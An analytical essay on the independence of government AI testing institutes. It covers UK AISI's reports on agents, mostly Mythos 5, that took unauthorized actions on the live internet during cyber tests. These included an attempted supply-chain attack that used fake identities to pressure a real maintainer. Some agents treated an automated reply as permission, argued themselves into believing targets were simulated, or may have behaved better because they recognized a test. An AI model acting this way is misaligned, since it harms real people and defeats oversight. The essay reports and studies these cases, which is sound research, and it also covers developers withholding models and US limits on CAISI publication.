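On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, staff had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations.

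| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found that no harm resulted, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

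The 19 actions were not independent of one another. Most belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5, and some agents reused accounts that another agent had left behind, so the figures aren't a measure of how often the model would behave this way in other settings.

The behavior was possible because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that the developers use to block hacking. Testers commonly did both when they wanted to measure a model's full ability. The agents did not break out of a sealed environment, and ordinary customers could not buy the models without the classifiers.

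The institute accepted part of the responsibility. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared solvable only by going beyond the intended limits. They had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, and they had no monitoring designed to catch such actions as they happened. The institute had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. But these mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

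The institute was much more critical of itself than of the companies, and its report did not criticize how Anthropic or OpenAI had trained or tested the models. It was also cautious about blaming a particular model for the worst case, which it attributed to "an agent". Anthropic confirmed that its model was responsible, according to *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Readers could probably have worked this out, since the report attributed most of the activity to Mythos 5.

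### How the companies and outsiders replied

Anthropic told Reuters it was grateful to the institute for its "leadership on this incident" and would carry out its own investigation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company pointed out that Mythos 5 had been running without its cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. That is accurate, and it draws attention to the test as well as the model.

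OpenAI said that both of its agent's actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. This seems more critical of its model than the institute's account, in which the agents were not specifically told to stay off the open internet. The two statements may refer to different runs or different parts of the instructions. OpenAI also promised to bring together institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to make high-risk testing safer.

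Neither company disputed the findings. Stronger criticism came from outside government. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's abilities and dangers, told Reuters the incident suggested that the company understood its models less well than it believed. The institute avoided such statements about a company. Other commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute's detailed admission of its own mistakes makes that unlikely, but an alarming report can evidently also advertise a developer's tools.

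### Results that conflict with a developer's claims

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its alignment evaluations showed Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra committed one serious kind of violation, unauthorized attacks, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, as Constantin reported. GPT-5.5 never completed one, though it faced a smaller set of tests.

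Both statements could be true, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still break a particular rule more often. In its headline finding, the institute compared Astra with earlier OpenAI models and did not say the company's claim was wrong. But customers who had read only OpenAI's claim would have learned something important from the report.

The institute also published evidence favorable to OpenAI. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, a clearer instruction that anything not listed was out of bounds reduced complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, but received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even after noting that no human had written it.

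The October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined the Mythos 5 incident in more detail. Institute researchers restarted the model's task in simulation, using the summary it had been working from. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though its usual answer, when asked directly, was that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

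Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that a human using AI coding tools might just as well have created. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues called this evidence of "motivated reasoning".

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

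| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues said they could not confidently credit better alignment for the improvement, because the newer models might have behaved well only because they recognized the test.

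XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described this as a disagreement with Anthropic over whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. The institute put it more mildly, saying only that the evidence can't settle the question. It still did not support a conclusion that would have helped Anthropic, whose own tests had also shown Mythos 5.1 behaving better than Mythos 5.

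The institute also qualified its results for OpenAI's model, but in that case the caveat favored the company. Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do in a real system. An institute that favored one partner would be less likely to publish caveats that cast doubt on that company's good results and make its competitor's bad results look less serious.

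Anthropic knew about the October findings in advance. The two teams shared and discussed their results, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside the institute's report. Anthropic called the model's behavior severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). The institute had full access to the reasoning of every model in the study, including Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reportedly withheld from the institute before the model's release in September. Public criticism had evidently not ended the research relationship. The institute also gave METR access to the incident records for an independent review, which was a useful check because the institute was partly reporting on its own mistakes.

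### Criticism of conduct and objections to releases

No institute is publicly known to have rebuked a partner for its conduct or advised against a release. No post title or summary in AISI's blog index, which ran to 26 October 2026 when searched, describes such a case. Searches of news coverage also found none, but they focused on the UK and did not systematically cover institutes in other countries. CAISI directly contradicted Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability, but it has no announced agreement with Z.ai.

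The absence of a public objection is weak evidence that UK AISI has never objected to a release. It could have objected in a private report to the developer or in advice to ministers, and a company that delayed a launch as a result would have little reason to explain why. The founding paper also says the institute is not responsible for release decisions, so staff may think public advice against a launch goes beyond their role.

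A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute has privately objected to at least one release, and a 20% chance that such an objection would have become public. After finding no public objection, the reader should lower the first estimate only to about 44%:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

### How hard it was to publish these findings

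The four reports show that institutes sometimes publish findings that embarrass a developer they depend on. UK AISI named its partners' models, reported high rates of misconduct and, in October, declined to endorse a favorable explanation for a partner's progress. It still needed access to both companies' next models when it published these findings.

But none of these cases shows that the institute would publish a damaging finding over a developer's serious objection. In August, it could hardly have kept the incident secret, because it had to tell GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected people what had happened. Both companies had also already disclosed their own incidents, including an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had included an earlier version of the Astra result in its system card before the institute published its report,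 and Anthropic released its own account of Mythos 5 on the same day as the institute. The cheating study embarrassed two competitors, so neither was singled out.

The reports also all concern misbehavior in hacking tests. They are weak evidence of whether the institute would be as open about poor protection against biological misuse, where it has spent months helping both companies build safeguards and has good security reasons to withhold details. A harder test would be a serious fault in one company's model that nobody else knew about and the company wanted to keep private. If the institute had already faced such a case and stayed silent, the public record would not show it.

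## Cases in which developers withheld models from an institute

Press reports say developers withheld unreleased models from UK AISI in early 2024 and again in September 2026. In early 2024 the institute was new, and the companies had not settled how testing would work. By September 2026 the institute had been testing their models for two years, and the US government had started to influence who could see them.

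### The access dispute of 2024

Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted the institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and how it would give feedback. The government replied that it would share findings with developers and expected them to deal with any risks before launch.

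In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute early access to their upcoming models. Anthropic had launched its Claude 3 models in March without the institute testing them first. Google DeepMind had come closest to keeping the promise, by allowing some testing of its Gemini models before their full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it.

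Two months later Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by December the institute had also tested OpenAI's o1. Practical difficulties therefore explain the delay better than unwillingness does, at least for these two companies. The dispute is not evidence of whether developers retaliate against critical reports, because the institute published no technical results until May 2024.

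### Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable went on general sale. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offered it to all customers that day. Mythos, which keeps the model's full abilities in cybersecurity and biology, went only to approved organizations.

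About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, although it had given access to similar US organizations. ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, but that is true only since mid-2024, because Anthropic had also left it out before the launch of Claude 3. Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, the institute could test it like any other customer, but it had missed the chance to test the model early and with fewer safeguards.

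Anthropic did not explain the decision when ITPro asked. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes a partial explanation from the launch announcement. Anthropic said there that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

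The British government avoided criticizing the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to the Financial Times, officials were concerned that the decision was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official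 described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

The administration had been tightening its control over access since June. That month, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". In July, the government was also reportedly approving the lists of partners that could use the two companies' restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House called participation voluntary, but that CNBC's sources disagreed.

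Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the September request. OpenAI's response is less clear. Both companies declined to comment. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company has publicly confirmed whether the institute tested any of these three models before launch.

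Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Meanwhile, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Trump administration. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that the institute would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The Straits Times noted that the administration and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal.

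### UK access from October to December

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute regained access after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it doesn't measure how long the institute went without a model. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

The institute's later work shows which kinds of access it regained:

- **OpenAI:** The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy cyber range shortly before the model's release in November, so pre-release access had resumed.
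- **Anthropic:** The institute included Mythos 5.1 in the study it published on 23 October, so it had received the model by then. There appears to be no public confirmation that it tested Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 before their release in November.
- **Google DeepMind:** The Telegraph's report covered the company's unreleased models, but no published test confirms that the institute has received one since.

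By early December the US government had therefore dropped its objection, but only OpenAI had demonstrably resumed giving the institute models before release.

### A poor natural experiment

On 4 August 2026, UK AISI disclosed the unauthorized actions that AI agents took during its tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Four weeks later, in September, Anthropic launched a new model without giving it to the institute. OpenAI gave the institute its own new model that same week. This is a little like a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control expose some organizations to a possible cause and leave others unexposed.

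This comparison is weak because it involves only two companies, and Anthropic's relations with the US government were much worse than OpenAI's. On 4 August, the same day as the disclosure, US officials also met technology leaders to finalize a pre-release security review of closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Either event could therefore have led to a refusal in early September.

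The short interval is also less striking than it seems. The institute had published its study of cheating by OpenAI and Anthropic models on 21 July, two weeks before the disclosure. Any model that Anthropic launched between then and 1 September would have come within four weeks of a critical report.

### Four explanations for the refusal

Retaliation, US policy, commercial haste and security worries could each explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. They lead to different expectations:

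| Explanation | When refusals should happen | Who should refuse | When access should return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Soon after a critical report | The developer the report damaged most | After the institute softens its reports, or the developer relents |
| US policy | After the US government sets up its own review | All US developers covered by the policy | When the US finishes its review or changes the policy |
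| Commercial haste | When a competitor is about to launch | Any developer short of time, with all outside testers affected | Soon after launch |
| Security worries | After a security incident or a jump in hacking ability | Developers of the models best at hacking | When the institute or the systems at risk are better protected |

Retaliation fits the events up to early September, when Anthropic, which had suffered most from the August disclosure, refused access. But OpenAI's conduct suggests that the institute doesn't usually lose access after publishing critical reports. OpenAI's models had the highest rates in the July cheating study, and the company supplied GPT-6 Astra about six weeks later. The institute published its critical report on Astra on 28 September and was testing GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after that.

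Anthropic's conduct in October is also hard to reconcile with retaliation. The institute's October study was more damaging to Mythos 5 than the August disclosure, yet Anthropic discussed the results with the institute and published its own assessment alongside the study. In that assessment, the company called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). A company that wanted to punish the institute would have had little reason to help with this study. Anthropic might still have retaliated in September and then changed its mind, perhaps because the incident was already public and cooperation would look better.

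A change in US policy best explains why access returned. The US government dropped its request, while the institute did not soften its reports. This explanation also fits the apparent interruption of Google DeepMind's cooperation, since the August disclosure attributed none of the unauthorized actions to that company's models. Anthropic's launch announcement supports it too, because it mentioned coordination with the US government and excluded all foreign organizations, not only UK AISI.

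Butcher wrote that the White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but the date of the order isn't public, and the first report of it came more than three weeks after the launch. Another difficulty with this explanation is that UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The order asked for the US to test models first, so US testers may already have finished with Astra, but neither government has published the dates of its tests. Anthropic also had more reason to be cautious than OpenAI, because it had recently withdrawn two models under a US directive and was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

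A rush to launch may have contributed, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra. But Anthropic found time to give the model to US testers. A rush also can't explain why the institute apparently still lacked the model in late September, when sharing it could no longer delay the launch.

The US official's stated security concern was the safety of American computer systems. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, also linked the White House's request to the growing cyber risks of AI models. Security in this sense was the stated reason for the US policy and can't be tested separately from it.

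Anthropic might instead have distrusted the institute's security, since the August disclosure described agents acting on the open internet from the institute's test systems. That would explain the timing. But the same incident involved one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI still gave the institute Astra, whose cyber abilities OpenAI rated "critical". The US had also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, before the incident.

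US policy is therefore the most likely main cause, and Anthropic's difficult relations with the administration could explain why it complied earlier than OpenAI. It is still possible that annoyance over the August disclosure made Anthropic more willing to comply. Evidence that could settle this includes the date of the White House request, the dates US testers received each model, and any messages between Anthropic and the institute in August.

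### No duty to report a refusal

The public learned of these refusals from journalists. Because UK testing is voluntary, developers do not have to disclose that they turned the institute down, and neither the institute nor ministers have to tell Parliament. The US government also did not have to tell the British public that it had asked companies to withhold models from a British agency. Mythos 5.1 had been in use for about a week before journalists reported that the institute had not tested it.

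In January 2026, British ministers declined to say which models the institute received before release. So when a model launches without a published British test, outsiders can't tell whether the developer withheld it, the institute chose not to test it, or the institute tested it and kept the results private.

This also makes it impossible to count refusals reliably. Journalists are more likely to notice a refusal if it involves a famous model or if officials want it known. A developer that supplied its main model but withheld a smaller one, or delivered a model too late for a useful test, might attract no attention. Claims that a refusal was the "first" therefore mean only that nobody has reported an earlier one.

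Both governments were also extending duties to report other problems. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Narayan was preparing amendments to a British cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches, but those rules would apply to companies that run critical infrastructure. As described, neither measure would require a developer to report that it had refused a test, because withholding a model is not a security incident.

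A minister could close much of this gap without new powers over developers by telling Parliament after each major launch whether the institute had asked for the model and when it arrived. A refusal would then do more damage to the developer's reputation.

### How an unused threat can still work

A developer can influence an institute without ever refusing it a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, under which nobody should have uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. The test is whether those affected can challenge, review and override the decisions. If the same test is applied to UK AISI, even a developer that gives it generous access dominates it, because the institute has nowhere to appeal if that access ends.

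The earlier calculation about when to publish shows how such a threat could go unnoticed. In that example, an institute valued a critical report at 4 and future tests at 8, so it published only if the chance of losing access was below one half. Suppose it has a critical finding about each of three developers, whose chances of cutting off access in response are 10%, 40% and 80%. It would publish the first two findings but not the third.

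Suppose an institute criticizes two developers but not a third, because it fears the third would withhold its models. Outsiders might see either of the first two refuse access, but never the third, so the developer the institute fears most would have a perfect record of cooperation. A low number of refusals can therefore mean that developers tolerate criticism or that the institute is afraid to criticize them.

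The US request gives the institute less reason to stay silent, because Washington might cut off access whatever the institute publishes. If the chance of this is 50%, the 8 future tests are worth only 4 on average. Staying silent is then worth 4, and publishing is worth 4 + 4(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the developer retaliates. Publishing is better unless retaliation is certain.

But government interference also gives developers an excuse to withhold models. A company risks much less damage to its reputation if it can point to a White House request than if it refuses a test on its own initiative. This could make retaliation more likely, because outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from compliance.

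## Government control over what an institute may publish

Governments, as well as developers, can keep an institute's findings from the public. In June 2026, US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though it could continue testing them. No report suggests that a developer asked for this, but American developers may still benefit from it.

### The testing process in Executive Order 14409

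President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It set a 60-day deadline for a new way of testing advanced models and put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a test would run as follows:

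1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
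4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using the process as a licensing requirement.

CAISI had been the government's main testing unit, but the order doesn't name it. The agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, when they design the process. The order doesn't list NIST among those the NSA director should consult about whether a particular model qualifies.

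The order also doesn't require anyone to publish results. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government receives models subject to "nondisclosure requirements". Those requirements could prevent the government from publishing results, depending on how officials and developers write them.

Hickok (2026) objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that companies would presumably learn their own scores while the public would not. The order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. By contrast, when the government assesses drugs or vehicle safety, it publishes at least some criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

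### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The date of the instruction is not public. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

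The instruction went further than the order, which classifies one benchmark, for hacking, and does not restrict what CAISI may publish about other subjects, such as biology or models that disobey instructions.

Stopping publication apparently didn't break any agreement with developers either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI had published by choice, so officials could stop it without changing a law or a contract.

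The government had also restricted information about CAISI's work before the order. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the department deleted its announcement of three testing agreements in May. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, and the companies made no public statement.

Members of both parties in Congress objected to the halt. In a letter dated 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His office released the letter on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In it, Budd welcomed the NSA's involvement and argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, but he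 did not argue that the public needed to know about weaknesses in American models.

In a letter on 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to reply by 1 September with a justification for the halt. He also asked about the deleted documents and the departure of two CAISI directors, including the one the department had dropped in April after only days in the job.

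### What stopped

The center published three reports on Chinese models after June, followed by guidance on other subjects. The Associated Press's report in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. The table compares the center's output before and after the Journal's story, using NIST's list of releases and the reports themselves.

| Type of publication | Before 9 June 2026 | After 9 June 2026 |
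|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone reports on American models | Two, both in late 2024 | None |
| Reports on Chinese models | Three, from September 2025 to May 2026 | Three, from July to September 2026 |
| Scores of named American models, for comparison | Included in reports on Chinese models | Still included in the GLM-5.2 report |
| Findings on Chinese censorship | Included in the Kimi K2 Thinking report, among others | Not among the stated aims of the GLM-5.2 report |
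| Guidance and testing methods | Several documents | At least two, on handling incidents and on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks |

Reports on Chinese models became more frequent after the reported halt. CAISI published three in the seven months to May 2026, and another three in the two months from 17 July to 17 September. Just Security counted five such reports between January 2025 and August 2026, two of them after the instruction.

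One possible explanation is that officials stopped all model reports in June and lifted the ban by mid-July. Such a ban would not be evident from the publication dates, because CAISI published its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 only 11 weeks apart and had left longer gaps before.

More likely, the instruction didn't cover Chinese models or officials soon made an exception for them. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the halt as applying to reports on "leading AI models", and the most capable models are American. CAISI also published its GLM-5.2 report two weeks before the order's deadline for the new testing process, so the report didn't have to wait for agencies to carry out the order. Khanna's letter also fits this explanation, because it refers to CAISI being blocked from publishing assessments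 yet quotes the Kimi K3 report that CAISI had published three weeks earlier.

If so, the halt mainly prevented new reports on American models. But CAISI had not published a stand-alone report on an American model for almost 18 months, so the halt may have made little difference unless CAISI was preparing one. No public source shows whether it was.

The clearest change concerns Chinese censorship. Khanna criticized CAISI for refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI systems manipulate content. In its December 2025 report, CAISI had described Kimi K2 Thinking as "highly censored in Chinese", but in the GLM-5.2 report it set out to assess only the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. Dropping the subject did not obviously help American developers, who could have used findings about their Chinese competitors' censorship to promote their own models. It also went against the administration's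 AI plan, which had directed CAISI to study the subject.

### The security case for secrecy

Gizmodo reported that the instruction followed growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is also good reason to keep some tests secret because, as Hickok acknowledged, a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A hostile government could also learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model that the model is worth stealing.

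These reasons don't explain the pattern of publication well. In July, CAISI reported publicly that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, would help develop attacks, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so these findings are probably more useful to an attacker than a report of similar abilities in a closed American model.

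The halt also kept little about American models secret, because UK AISI and the developers continued to publish information about the models' hacking abilities. CAISI could have published its conclusions while withholding its test questions and attack methods, as UK AISI did.

Secrecy can create security risks of its own. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become targets. If the government finds a weakness in a model but doesn't publish it, companies that use the model can't protect themselves unless the developer or an official warns them privately.

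### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. By then, the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information about the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The headline refers to allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI, but no evidence has emerged to support them.

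The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. The office had also reportedly asked developers to let the US government test new models before UK AISI did. This White House office was therefore involved in deciding what CAISI could publish, which models a foreign institute could test and what the public could learn about the new rules.

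The government may have good reason to withhold the hacking benchmark or the exact threshold for a covered model, but it has less reason to withhold the rules on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and disputes. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asked what happens if, after 30 days, the government has not finished its tests or still disagrees with the developer about how to fix a problem. The order doesn't cover these cases. Because the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it might expect the government to retaliate. If the framework covers them, the developers that helped design it may know the rule, but the public doesn't.

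### Informal reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The story doesn't name the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Formally, the center answers to the director of NIST and then to the Commerce Secretary. A second, informal reporting line could let White House staff influence an assessment without leaving a formal record. For example, a staff member might suggest by phone that testers describe a fault as "moderate" instead of "serious". Other agencies would then receive the milder assessment with no way of knowing that the wording had changed.

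Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials could alter or mute findings "in deference to the tech industry". No public evidence shows that this has happened. But if the center publishes nothing about American models, outsiders would be unlikely to notice such interference, because they couldn't compare the center's findings with UK AISI's or the developers' own.

Others thought closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It needed both, since it had a small budget and no permanent director. A warning might also have more effect if it reached the White House directly. A published report can usually only embarrass a developer, whereas the administration has shown that it can force one to withdraw a model.

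The evidence for these benefits is weak so far. The Associated Press did not report any increase in the center's budget. The new testing process did not yet exist when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The department apparently acted after a tip from another company, according to the Brennan Center. More money also would not make up for a loss of independence if the center had to please the White House to keep that money.

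### What British ministers could do

British ministers could probably impose a similar halt. UK AISI is part of a government department, and its founding paper doesn't commit it to publishing any particular result. Ministers could also apply pressure less visibly, through the institute's budget or by asking it to delay a report until after a trade negotiation.

The institute's recent publications show no sign of a ban like the American one. In the two months after the Journal's story, AISI published its study of cheating by OpenAI and Anthropic models, its disclosure of unauthorized actions during its own tests, and an account of its attacks on the systems that frontier companies use to monitor AI internally. Its later reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 also named the models and described serious misbehavior. These publications are good evidence that ministers generally allow critical reports,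 but they can't show whether ministers have stopped a particular one.

The US government may also influence some British reports. UK AISI and CAISI jointly published their first evaluations of named American models in 2024, but their latest joint model report was on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. UK AISI can still publish alone, as it did with Astra and Mythos. But a joint report on an American model would presumably need CAISI's agreement, and CAISI might have to ask the White House.

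### Political control and industry capture

The halt reduced CAISI's independence, but the available evidence doesn't show that the industry caused it. Carpenter and Moss count a policy shift as capture only if the industry deliberately brought it about. The known participants are government officials, and Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while some officials thought it assigned a new group to do CAISI's work. Rivalry between agencies could therefore explain the halt without any pressure from developers.

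OpenAI's position also complicates the idea that developers wanted a weaker institute. It called for a stronger CAISI about a week before the Journal's story, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may prefer civilian specialists it already knows to an intelligence agency. But a developer could want a well-funded institute that finds faults in its models and still prefer private reports. OpenAI's support for CAISI is therefore better evidence that it values the testing than that it wants the results published.

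People close to the industry may have influenced the order itself. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, helped persuade Trump to postpone it in May. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition after officials cut this to 30. This suggests that influential outsiders could get the order changed, but the reported change concerned the length of the review, not what CAISI could publish.

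Political control could also make it easier for developers to capture an institute later. If one White House office controls publication, a developer that wants to soften a finding has to persuade only that office, when it might otherwise have to persuade many technical staff, some of whom would refuse or complain. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

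Developers can benefit from political control without asking for it. CAISI publishes the faults of Chinese models but keeps its findings about American partners private. A developer that expects no public report has less reason to withhold a model, so the halt might improve CAISI's access and help it find more faults. The public would benefit if developers then fixed those faults, but would not learn which companies had not.

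However, developers also lose the ability to cite a published CAISI report that confirms their safety claims, and unpublished rules make it harder for them to predict what the government will do. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, which could hurt American companies' sales abroad.

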